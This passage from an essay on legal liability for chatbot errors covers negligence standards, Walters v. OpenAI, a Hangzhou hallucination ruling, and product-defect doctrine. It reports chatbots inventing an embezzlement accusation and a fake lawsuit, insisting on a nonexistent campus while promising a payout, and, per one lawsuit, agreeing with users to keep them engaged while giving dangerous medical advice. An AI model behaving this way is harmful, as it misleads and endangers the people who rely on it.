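The burden includes the value of any true answers the check blocks. If the check blocks one true answer in 20, and users value a true answer at 60 cents, the blocked answers add 3 cents to the burden. Running the check costs another 2 cents, which brings the total to 5 cents, so the provider still has to add the check. A second check that halved the remaining falsehoods would prevent only another 5 cents of loss per answer, and at some point the next check would cost more than it saved. By Hand's test, a provider may stop there, even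 though it could remove more errors.

Even if people cannot read every answer a chatbot gives, the provider could also have them check only the riskiest ones. Suppose that 20,000 of every million answers accuse a named person or firm of wrongdoing, and that these include eight of the ten harmful falsehoods. A check that catches half of the eight would prevent $80,000 of loss, or $4 for each answer checked. At $30 an hour, that would pay for eight minutes of a human checker's time. Comparing Wolf River's name with the Attorney General's list of defendants would take less time than that, and the provider could withhold the accusation until the check was done.

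These sums look more precise than they are. Hand himself wrote in 1949, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, that courts can seldom put numbers on the factors in his formula. Even a good estimate of the loss can mislead if the provider measures harm by lost income. A false accusation that gets a cleaner fired would then count for much less than one that gets a surgeon fired, and the provider would owe the cleaner less care under the formula.

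Under the formula, a dollar the provider saves also counts the same as a dollar a stranger loses. If the check in the example cost 11 cents an answer, the provider could leave it out without being negligent, and the victims would have no negligence claim even though they gained nothing from the saving. A court that uses the formula also usually takes the activity for granted. It asks whether a driver drove carefully, but rarely whether the trip was worth making. A provider could therefore pass the test for each precaution while offering a feature that did more harm than good, such as unprompted summaries of people's legal troubles.

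### Careless words and careless acts

Courts have been slower to require care in what people say than in what they do. For a long time, people who lost money by relying on careless advice had no claim under English law unless they had a contract or a similar relationship with the adviser. The House of Lords changed this in *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964). Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, had booked advertising for a client, Easipower, and would have to pay for it if Easipower did not. The agency had its own bank ask Easipower's bank, Heller, whether the client was financially sound. Heller replied that Easipower was good for its ordinary business, but said it gave this opinion "without responsibility". Easipower failed, and the agency lost about £17,000.

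The judges held that someone who gives information carelessly can be liable if he has accepted responsibility for it toward a person who reasonably relies on it. The agency still lost, because Heller had expressly declined responsibility.

The judges had good reasons to be cautious. Lord Pearce, one of the five, wrote that "words are more volatile than deeds." A contaminated bottle of ginger beer can poison only those who drink from it, but a mistaken sentence can reach thousands of people the speaker never had in mind. People also casually offer opinions at parties that they would not put in a professional letter. If careless speakers had to pay for every resulting loss, many would stop offering useful information.

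These reasons apply only partly to chatbots. A general chatbot answers strangers' questions on any subject, so its provider could face claims with no obvious limit. But the chatbot answers a particular person's question, much as Heller did, while a newspaper addresses anyone who picks it up. A provider that advertises its chatbot as a research assistant also cannot plausibly compare its answers to casual remarks at a party.

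*Hedley Byrne* offers little to people who are only the subject of a false answer, since Wolf River did not rely on Google's information. The House of Lords did let a man sue over a careless job reference in *Spring v. Guardian Assurance* (1994), but he had worked for the company that supplied it. A firm with no such connection to the provider usually has to sue for defamation. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose defamation liability without fault. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence, so a court has to decide what reasonable care means for a company that publishes statements nobody has read.

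### *Walters v. OpenAI*

On May 3, 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of the gun-rights website AmmoLand, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had brought against Washington's attorney general. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had a copy of the complaint. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, he pasted parts of it into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately. When he then gave ChatGPT a link to the document, it replied that it had no internet connection and could not read the page, but after several more attempts it produced a summary. The summary described an embezzlement case and identified the culprit as Mark Walters, a radio host, whom it called the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer.

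Walters had never held either post, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. ChatGPT supplied the full text of a complaint in a nonexistent case, *Gottlieb v. Walters*. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the story was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Gwinnett County, Georgia, where Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial on May 19, 2025.

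She first held that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. He had received replies from ChatGPT that it could not open the link and that its training data ended before the real lawsuit began. OpenAI had also warned users about errors, and Riehl knew from experience that the chatbot could give "flat-out fictional responses".

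The judge added that Riehl had not believed the accusations, but the evidence for this was mixed. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quotes Riehl's testimony that the accusations were "very convincing" and that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". By that account, Riehl learned the truth only when he spoke to Alan Gottlieb, the foundation's founder. Riehl spent an hour and a half finding out whether Walters was a thief, so he had not dismissed the possibility.

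The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. He had to prove at least negligence and, because the judge classified him as a public figure, actual malice as well. The judge found that he had "identified no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher" in OpenAI's position would have used (Dori, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut him. The judge also found that OpenAI "exercised reasonable care in designing and releasing ChatGPT", citing its efforts to reduce hallucinations and its repeated warnings (Bar and Bench, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, 2025).

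Finally, Walters could not recover any damages. He admitted that he knew of no loss and was not claiming one, though he noted in his brief that he could not know whether the accusation had lost him business. Georgia law barred punitive damages because he had not asked for a retraction. He argued that asking would have been pointless, since OpenAI maintained that it had made no statement to retract.

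Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it knew that ChatGPT made things up and kept it online, which is close to premise 1 of the argument for a moral difference. In his brief, he compared the company to a neighborhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not", and noted that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". According to the ABA Journal, Walters's lawyer told the court that "a prudent man would take care not to unleash" a system that invents false statements about people.

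The judge replied that a publisher is not negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". The judge explained that Walters's rule would amount to strict liability, because operating ChatGPT would make OpenAI liable for its errors "no matter the care it took". *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the order at length.

The judge is making the parity objection here, and it correctly answers Walters's argument. OpenAI could be certain of making thousands of mistakes, but that certainty comes mostly from scale, as it does for the large building company. Walters needed to identify a precaution that OpenAI should have taken and had not.

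ChatGPT had already reported that it could not read the document. A rule that withheld summaries of documents the system could not open might have prevented the false accusation, and users would have lost only invented summaries. It would take an expert to judge whether OpenAI could have built such a rule reliably in early 2023, and Walters offered no expert evidence on what OpenAI should have done differently.

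Musser, Wang and Karr (2024), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, which supported neither side, had urged the court to look for something of this kind. They distinguish a general awareness that chatbots hallucinate from "specific instances of unreasonably risky conduct". Such conduct might be a design choice made before release. They compare a provider's failures after release to an employer's failure to supervise an employee, and they note that providers can filter out particular claims about particular people. OpenAI had reportedly done this for Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who complained that ChatGPT had defamed him. Walters's brief alleged that OpenAI would not say whether it had done anything to stop ChatGPT from repeating the claims about him. If it had done nothing after he sued, that would be a better reason to blame it than the original answer.

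The ruling may have limited influence, because the claim was weak in so many ways. A Georgia trial court's decision does not bind courts in other states. In *Starbuck v. Google*, Adams declined to follow it at an early stage of the case, noting that the Georgia court ruled after the parties had exchanged evidence and that Delaware law does not require the recipient to have believed the statement. According to Inforrm (2026), Walters might also have struggled in England, where a claimant has to show serious harm to reputation, but courts are unlikely to keep assuming that reasonable users distrust chatbots as people come to rely on them more.

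American courts will have other chances to consider the matter. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counts nine such claims filed by June 2026. The two latest allege that AI summaries overstated the accusations in real documents, a common complaint against newspapers. Reasonable care is easier to define in these cases because a careful publisher would compare the summary with the document.

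### The campus that did not exist

The Hangzhou case began in 2025, when a man asked a chatbot about university admissions. The chatbot described a campus that the university did not have and kept insisting it existed after he objected. When he produced evidence, the chatbot told him he would receive 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its information was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

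The court dismissed the claim, but reports disagree about when. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates the ruling to January 2026, while CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates it to December 2025. They cite a December 29 notice on the court's own WeChat account that the judgment had already taken effect. December is therefore more credible, and the ruling probably became widely known abroad in January.

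On the promise, the court held that a chatbot is not a legal person and cannot commit itself to anything, and that the provider had not authorized it to make commitments on the company's behalf. The user also could not reasonably rely on such an offer. This seems fair, because Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's own fares, which customers expect an airline to know, whereas hardly anyone would expect a general chatbot to settle a claim against its maker in the middle of a conversation.

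The court then applied fault liability rather than strict liability because it treated the chatbot as a service, and China's strict liability rules for products do not apply to services. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports three further reasons: generating text is not generally a high-risk activity, developers have limited control over the answers, and strict liability could hinder innovation. The user therefore had to show that the provider had been careless and had caused him harm. He also failed to show harm, because the false information had not affected any of his later decisions.

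The provider's duties depended on the kind of content. According to CTILS, the court expected providers to review illegal and harmful material strictly, but did not require them to guarantee that everything else was accurate. Chinese rules on generative AI call for effective measures to improve accuracy, which the court read as a duty to make an effort, not to achieve a particular result. It thought checking every answer for accuracy was not technically feasible.

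Providers also have to tell users about the system's limits. This provider had put notices on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places on the screen. For questions that affect personal safety or property, the court would expect a specific warning when the user needs it.

The last duty was to use industry-standard technical measures, so that the chatbot is about as reliable as the market average. The court would demand more of a chatbot used in health care, counseling or emotional companionship. This provider ran a general service, had completed the government's security filings and assessments, and produced evidence of several layers of safeguards, so the court found that it had met this duty.

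It makes sense to adjust the level of care to the stakes, as Hand's formula implies, because an error about a dose of medicine causes a larger loss than an error about a campus. The court's point about feasibility is weaker. A provider that cannot check every answer can still check some, and this user gave the system an excellent reason to check one by disputing it. Telling a chatbot that it is wrong does not inform anyone at the company, but a provider could design the chatbot to look for a source whenever a user disputes a fact. If that was affordable in 2025, the chatbot's repeated insistence on its answer was a worse failure than its first mistake.

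### When a whole industry accepts the same error

Both courts judged the provider partly by comparing it with other providers. In Georgia, OpenAI's efforts were "industry-leading", while in Hangzhou matching the market was enough. Such comparisons are of little use if every provider leaves out the same affordable check, because each still meets the average and the one that does slightly more than the rest still leads the industry. According to the post on Eric Goldman's blog, OpenAI, as the dominant company, "essentially sets its own industry standard" and will probably always satisfy it, while smaller companies may struggle to.

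Hand had dealt with this problem in 1932, in the *T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when they ran into a gale, and two of the barges sank. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains had not heard the weather reports that would have sent them into harbor. Most tug owners did not supply radios then. Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, because a receiver was cheap and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but said courts must decide for themselves whether it is.

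Common practice is evidence of what reasonable care requires, but it is stronger evidence against a company that falls below it than for one that meets it. Musser and colleagues mostly use it against companies that fall below it, arguing that a developer may be negligent if it fails to adopt a safeguard that has become an industry norm. When other companies can afford a safeguard, the developer usually can too. But if no company has adopted it, that may be because it doesn't work, because it costs too much or because nobody has made companies pay for the harm.

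The last possibility is more likely when the harm falls on strangers. A tolerance that a factory has agreed with its customer gives a court some evidence of what is reasonable, but no provider agreed its standards with Wolf River. Commercial pressure probably leads providers to remove errors that annoy their customers, but gives them much less reason to protect anyone else.

There is also some evidence that the AI industry has lagged. The benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticized gave developers across the industry a reason to reward guessing. A provider could follow common practice by training its model to do well on them and still fail to take reasonable care.

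Judges can also be too quick to overrule an industry. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington found eye doctors negligent for not testing a woman for glaucoma until she was 32, although the profession did not routinely test patients under 40. The judges stressed that the test was cheap and harmless. But only about one in 25,000 people under 40 had the disease. If the test cost $10, doctors would have to spend about $250,000 to find each case, and more if false alarms needed investigation. Saving someone's sight might still be worth that much, but the judges did not make this calculation. The following year, the state's legislature responded with a law meant to restore the profession's standard.

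A court reviewing a provider's practices needs figures that the judges in *Helling* lacked, such as how many harmful errors a check would catch, how many true answers it would block and how much it would cost to run. Providers hold most of this information, and victims have to hire experts to interpret it. Musser and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could make lawsuits more expensive. People with modest losses may be unable to afford to sue, so a provider could escape liability for years without anyone examining its standards.

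Clay Calvert, writing for the think tank AEI, expects the Georgia ruling to encourage AI companies to disclose their products' faults and work to reduce errors. The ruling should have that effect, because the judge counted OpenAI's efforts in its favor. The mock jurors in Viscusi's experiments, by contrast, gave companies little credit for a sound analysis of risk. But a company that only has to match its rivals has no legal reason to adopt a safeguard that none of them uses.

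### Legal care and moral blame

"Reasonable" can mean what companies in an industry usually do, or what they morally ought to do, giving proper weight to everyone they might harm. Meeting the first standard does not morally excuse a provider, just as it did not excuse the tugs' owners. Suppose a provider meets the second standard. It has adopted every check that costs less than the harm it would prevent, counting a stranger's loss as fully as its own and taking extra care with accusations that money cannot easily repair. It knows that some of its answers will still be false, and it could make false answers rarer by spending much more or refusing many more questions. It may owe compensation to the people those answers harm, but it is hard to see what it should be blamed for, so premise 4 is wrong if it implies that this provider is also blameworthy.

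A court's finding on negligence is less informative, because it depends on what the parties prove. Walters lost partly because he had no expert witness. A better-prepared plaintiff might have shown that the same company, with the same chatbot, had left out something it should have included.

Negligence law also measures people against a reasonable person in their position, while blame depends more on what they knew. A two-person start-up might overlook a safeguard that any competent developer would have used. It would be negligent, but if its founders had honestly tried to learn what was needed, they would deserve only mild criticism. A leading provider might find in unpublished tests that its chatbot tends to invent crimes when it cannot open a link. No rival knows about the problem, so no industry standard covers it, and an outside expert could truthfully testify that the provider's safeguards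 are the best available. If the provider could fix the fault cheaply and doesn't, it is more to blame than the start-up.

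## Defective design

In negligence cases, courts consider how carefully a company behaved, but in product liability cases they consider what was wrong with its product. For one kind of defect, the company is liable no matter how careful it was. If a false answer is a defect of that kind, the provider owes compensation for the harm the answer causes.

### Three kinds of defect

In 1998 the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, defined three kinds of product defect in its Restatement (Third) of Torts. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints the definitions. A manufacturing defect is a unit's departure from its intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. A design defect is a fault in the plan, present in every unit, that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided. A product has a warning defect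 if the seller left out reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

A maker's liability for a defective design or warning depends on what was reasonable, but it is liable for a manufacturing defect "even though all possible care was exercised". The idea of liability without carelessness goes back to a 1944 Californian case in which a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Most of the judges inferred that the bottler had been careless. Justice Roger Traynor wrote separately that the bottler should be liable even if it had been careful, and in 1963 he persuaded the whole court.

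Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, quotes the drafters' reasons for this rule. Victims often can't prove carelessness even when it caused the defect. Makers who pay for every flawed unit invest more in safety, and their prices reflect the cost of defects. Because makers choose how much to spend on quality control, they also know that a predictable number of flawed units will reach customers, which the drafters say involves "an element of deliberation about the amount of injury".

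That observation closely resembles premises 1 and 2 of the argument for a moral difference, applied to bottles. But the drafters offer it as a reason to make the bottler pay, and they don't call anyone reckless for having a quality control budget.

### A flawed unit or the plan at work

A bottler that expects one bottle in a million to leave its factory cracked can't use that forecast as a defense, because a court compares the cracked bottle with its intended design. If a court likewise compared each chatbot answer with the true answer the provider wanted, every false answer would be defective, and a 2% error rate would be no defense either.

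An individual answer, however, has no design specification. The provider specifies a model, a way of sampling from it and perhaps some filters, and all of these presumably ran as specified when the false claim about Wolf River appeared. In *Ford v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI also reprints, the driver of a nearly new pickup blamed a manufacturing defect for a crash in which its rear axle came loose. A jury awarded him $215,380, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury had not been required to find that the truck deviated from Ford's "specifications or planned output". It is more natural to say that a provider planned a system that usually gives true answers, though a lawyer could argue that its planned output is true answers.

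On that view, a chatbot has a manufacturing defect only when something corrupts a particular copy, for example if a damaged file on one server makes the model produce nonsense there. An ordinary false answer comes from the same software everyone uses, so any defect behind it would be a design defect.

The choice between these readings changes what a victim has to prove and who bears the loss when nobody could have prevented the error.

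| | The answer is a flawed unit | The chatbot is badly designed |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove | The answer was false and caused the harm | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, the chatbot was not reasonably safe without it, and its absence caused the harm |
| Does the provider's care matter? | No | Yes, in effect |
| Who bears the loss from residual errors? | The provider | The victim |
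| Who bears the loss from chosen errors? | The provider | The provider, if the alternative was reasonable |

The provider of the earlier chatbot added a check that halved its harmful falsehoods, leaving an expected loss of 10 cents an answer. A further check would save another 5 cents an answer but cost 8, so the provider leaves it out. The provider pays for the remaining losses if each false answer counts as a flawed unit, but the victims bear them if they can claim only for bad design. Neither rule gives the provider a reason to buy the 8-cent check. But if the answers are worth less than 10 cents each after other costs, only the rule that makes the provider pay gives it a reason to withdraw the chatbot.

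The design reading fits the definitions better, but the drafters' reasons apply quite well to some chatbot errors. A chatbot might give the right dose of a medicine 999 times in 1,000 and, because it samples its words at random, a dangerous dose once. The user who gets that dose is in much the same position as the waitress with the bottle. She was unlucky, the company knew that somebody would be, and she has little hope of showing what went wrong inside the system.

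### What counts as a reasonable alternative

A person who claims that a design was defective usually has to describe a better one that is practical, affordable, and preserves what made the product useful. A motorcycle isn't defective merely because a car would protect the rider better. Similarly, someone who claims that a chatbot is defective has to compare it with another chatbot, even though an encyclopedia makes fewer mistakes.

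Such alternatives exist for many errors, since providers can adjust how readily a model answers when it is unsure. Wolf River could propose a design that withholds an accusation against a company if none of the cited pages mention that company, but would still need an expert to say how many true statements the rule would block. Except where courts ease the victim's burden of proof, this test is effectively the same as Hand's comparison of costs and risks. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, likewise observes that "strict" liability for designs and warnings has moved toward negligence.

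States differ on the details. Pennsylvania courts don't follow the 1998 Restatement, because the state's highest court declined to adopt it. According to Steenson, the Minnesota Supreme Court held in *Kallio v. Ford Motor Co.* that proof of a feasible alternative is not a formal element of the victim's case. He doubts that this meaningfully separates design liability from negligence.

A chatbot's design may also be hard to judge because nobody can trace an error to a particular decision. Dickinson gives the example of a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. The cause could be the code, the training data or an interaction between several parts. He mentions a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis to judge an AI system by comparing its conduct with that of humans and other algorithms, without examining its inner workings. That would spare victims an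 expensive inquiry, but it would also bring back the problem of the tugs without radios, since a carelessly designed chatbot could pass if its rivals were no better.

### Unavoidably unsafe products

Providers might prefer an older category, products that nobody yet knows how to make safe. Section 402A of the previous Restatement, published in 1965, made sellers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products, but a note to it, comment k, made an exception for this category. LSU Law's *Comment k* (2002) reproduces the note's main example, the rabies vaccine. The vaccine often seriously harmed the people who received it, but selling it was justified because untreated rabies led to a dreadful death. Under comment k, the seller is not strictly liable merely for supplying a useful product with "a known but apparently reasonable risk" (quoted in Bexis 2011).

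A provider could use that phrase to defend a chatbot that it knows will make some mistakes it can't remove, but that it thinks does more good than harm. But comment k covers only dangers that are unavoidable in the present state of knowledge. It could therefore excuse unavoidable errors but not errors the provider chose to tolerate, and someone would still have to decide which are which.

The vaccine's justification also depends on who benefits. The person who risked injury from the vaccine was the person it might save from rabies. A user who asks a chatbot about her symptoms is in a roughly similar position, if she has no better source of advice. But Wolf River lost a contract because of an answer that gave it no benefit. And the alternative to most chatbot answers is a search or a phone call, which is much less dangerous than going without the vaccine.

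Judges have disagreed about how freely to apply the exception, even to medicines. In *White v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1988), the Ohio Supreme Court held that a vaccine is not unavoidably unsafe simply because it is a vaccine, and that courts must decide case by case. Douglas (1988) agreed with that principle but dissented from the majority's finding that Wyeth's whooping cough vaccine qualified for the exception. Bexis reads comment k more broadly, as sparing prescription medicines from all design claims if the maker prepares them properly and gives adequate warnings.

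In *Generic Product Risks*, Page would instead hold makers strictly liable for risks that come from a product's design or nature. A provider would then have to pay for residual errors too. This approach has some merit. Comment k explains why it can be right to sell a dangerous product, but a product can be worth selling even if its maker has to compensate the people it injures.

### Mushrooms and charts

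All of this assumes that a false answer can be a product defect. American courts have mostly held that false information in a book can't be. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which had imported the book from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited it.

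The federal appeals court in California ruled for Putnam. It held that product liability law covers a book's paper and binding but not the ideas in it, because the threat of liability without fault could seriously inhibit people from sharing ideas and theories. It also rejected the negligence claim, holding that a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of its books. A publisher could therefore print a potentially fatal error without checking it and owe readers no compensation, unless it had promised them accuracy or taken on the job of checking.

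The same court had been much stricter about charts for pilots. After an airliner crashed near Las Vegas in 1964, the insurer blamed a chart made by Jeppesen, a company that turned government data into graphic charts. The chart's numbers were correct, but its drawings of the approach from above and from the side seemed to share a scale, although one covered 15 miles and the other three. In 1981 the court accepted that the chart was a defective product. In a 1985 case about a crash in Alaska, it upheld strict liability for a Jeppesen chart even though the error was in the government's landing procedure, which the chart had reproduced faithfully.

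In the mushroom case, the judges compared a chart, as a highly technical tool, to a compass. They compared the encyclopedia to a book on how to use a compass, which they called "pure thought and expression". They added that software might count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

A chatbot can resemble either a book or a chart. If someone asks how to recognize a death cap and then inspects a mushroom herself, she is using the chatbot as a book. If she photographs the mushroom, asks whether she can eat it and gets the answer "yes", she is using it more as a pilot uses a chart, because the system has applied the knowledge for her. The distinction is not entirely sharp, since both answers are words and a careful person would double-check either. But it matters morally, because the provider takes on more of the judgment when an answer leaves less of it to the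 user.

### Defamation as a design defect

In *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), the media law scholar Nina Brown proposed that courts treat chatbot defamation as a matter of product liability. A court would ask whether the company could reasonably have designed the chatbot to defame people less often, and whether it had warned users adequately. It would not have to determine what a speaker knew about a statement that no person composed.

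The proposal rightly focuses on the decision the provider made before release. Its weakness is that product liability law compensates people for injuries to their bodies and property, not for lost reputation. Steenson cites a 1997 Minnesota ruling that lets buyers of goods sue for economic damage but requires other parties to show physical injury. Wolf River, a Minnesota company, bought nothing from Google and suffered no physical injury.

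The Constitution is a further obstacle. *Gertz* prevents states from imposing defamation liability without fault, so the cracked-bottle rule is unavailable and only the version that resembles negligence could apply. Public figures would probably gain nothing from it. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the preacher Jerry Falwell had to show actual malice in his suit over a *Hustler* magazine parody, even though he relied on emotional distress instead of defamation. Judges would likely require the same of Robby Starbuck if he relabeled his defamation claim as one for defective design.

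Dickinson thinks the change is unnecessary because defamation law can already cover falsehoods produced by a badly designed machine. In a Georgia case from 1983, a phone company printed a transmission repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear", and the shop could sue for libel although the misprint was unintentional. In Dickinson's view, a provider is liable for a defamatory answer if a defective design produced it. If no better design was available, the provider is liable only if it learns of the falsehood and keeps publishing it when it could have corrected it. This approach is simpler than Brown's and would lead to much the same inquiry. It also matches the moral position fairly closely, because it holds providers responsible for errors they could have designed out and for errors somebody has told them about.

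### Chatbots in American courts

Product liability claims over chatbots have progressed furthest in cases of death or injury. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become intensely attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. One of the company's arguments, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, was that its app was software and not a tangible good.

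Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let the claim proceed on May 21, 2025. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, she treated the app as a product where the alleged defect was in its design, but not where it was in ideas or expressions within the app. The alleged faults included the lack of an age check. The defendants had also argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but Conway replied that they had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech (Brittain, 2025).

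*Garcia* was not about false information, and it offers limited guidance on false answers. Conway's distinction clearly treats a missing age check as a matter of design, but it doesn't settle how to treat a false statement about a medicine, which is both the content of an answer and the result of design choices. She also ruled before hearing any evidence. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that she inferred from events in 2021 that Google knew the product was defective, when Google may have believed that later changes had fixed the problem. She refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court has reviewed her reasoning.

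A suit filed in San Francisco in July 2026 concerns false information. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes it as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. The plaintiff, Florida pastor Scott Winters, asked ChatGPT in 2025 about dizziness and changes in his blood pressure. According to Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, Winters alleges that over hundreds of messages ChatGPT told him to rest in his recliner and said he would need eight to ten episodes before the matter was urgent. In July 2025 a blood clot blocked an artery in his lung and nearly killed him. One of his doctors allegedly blamed the clot on his long immobility.

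Besides the false statements, Winters objects to ChatGPT's design. He claims that OpenAI made it remember personal details and agree with users so that they would keep coming back, and that these features kept him from seeking help. This brings his claim closer to *Garcia* and further from the mushroom book case. OpenAI replies that the model had mechanisms to recognize a possible medical crisis and direct the user to professional care. If those mechanisms work for nearly everyone and failed Winters by chance, his case is like that of the cracked bottle. If they would have failed anyone who described the same symptoms over several weeks, the design is at fault, and he has a better chance of showing what OpenAI should have changed.

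His complaint also cites research in which ChatGPT Health missed more than half of high-risk emergencies. OpenAI released that product in January 2026, six months after his embolism, so the finding is weak evidence about the model he used.

Winters has his messages, but other victims may not. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who took advice from ChatGPT on cutting chloride out of his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation and never learned exactly what the chatbot had told him. Difficulty of proof is one of the drafters' reasons for strict liability, and proof is harder here than with a broken bottle because the conversation may be lost.

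State governments have sued too. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI includes two product liability counts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. Eight more states sued on October 14, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list dangerous medical advice among the harms alleged. The main charge in those eight suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, so they may do little to settle what a defect is.

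Providers deny that the law of defective products applies to them. OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google argues that product claims don't suit chatbots' changing outputs, as Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports. In the California cases against OpenAI that the courts have grouped together, the company calls ChatGPT a "software based service". According to the National Law Review, this label would settle whether product law applies if a court accepted it. The Hangzhou court accepted it, and American courts have usually viewed software the same way, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes. But the label would defeat only the product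 claims, and a careless service provider can still be liable for negligence.

Whether something is called a product or a service makes no moral difference, because a falsely stated dose is just as dangerous either way. OpenAI also argued in Walters's case that it had made no statement. If it had supplied neither a statement nor a product, a victim would have trouble under both defamation and product liability law, even though the company plainly supplied something.

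### The European directive

The European Union has settled part of this by legislation. Directive 2024/2853 makes makers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant has shown that this is likely.

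The directive keeps a defense for makers if no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. A provider could hardly use this defense for hallucinations, because the provider itself published the error rate.

It is less clear whether the directive covers harm from false information. Its preamble states that information is not a product and gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the previous directive in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had advised applying grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours had a painful toxic reaction, and the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, an injured user would argue that the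 software was defective, and the provider would argue that the harm came from information. No court has yet ruled on this question under the new directive.

The directive doesn't cover harm to reputation. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Only individuals can claim under it, so neither Wolf River nor the Munich publishers could have used it. They would have to rely on national law, as the publishers did.

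### Liability without blame

Pushaw, in *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability*, describes an influential theory behind strict liability, that businesses should pay for the accidents their products cause, just as they pay for materials. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) put more weight on the injured consumer's right to redress from the company that sold the defective product. Both accounts explain why a bottler should pay the waitress without implying that the bottler deserves blame.

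So even if a court treated false answers as manufacturing defects, like cracked bottles, the ruling would not support the argument for a moral difference, because it would decide who pays rather than who is to blame. The law's leniency toward publishers also does not show that they behave better than providers. American courts exempt publishers to protect the exchange of ideas, even though a publisher's decision about how much to spend on checking involves the same "element of deliberation" that the drafters attributed to manufacturers.

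A blameless provider may still owe compensation, but Dickinson suggests that private insurance is a more efficient remedy for people whom an AI system injures without fault. That may work for car accidents, where drivers already carry insurance. Under that approach to false accusations, Wolf River would have to pay premiums against Google's mistakes. The drafters' reasoning favors making the provider pay, since they wanted consumers who benefit from a product to share the cost of its unavoidable injuries through its price. Many people use chatbots for free, but a provider could still spread the cost among its subscribers and advertisers far more easily than one solar installer could absorb it.

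American courts distinguish owing compensation from deserving blame when they award punitive damages. In Richard Grimshaw's case against Ford, the car's defective fuel tank was enough to make the company owe him compensation, but punitive damages also required evidence of what its managers had known and decided.

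## Warnings and the user's share of responsibility

Most chatbots carry a warning about errors. The notice under ChatGPT's text box, for example, has read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the judge credited OpenAI with having "taken extensive steps" to warn users of errors, the ABA Journal reported. Google has relied on its own notices in other lawsuits.

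Such a notice might reduce a provider's responsibility by stopping an answer from being an assertion, by obtaining the user's consent to the risk of error, or by giving the user a duty to check. Each requires something different of the notice and its reader.

### Taking back an assertion

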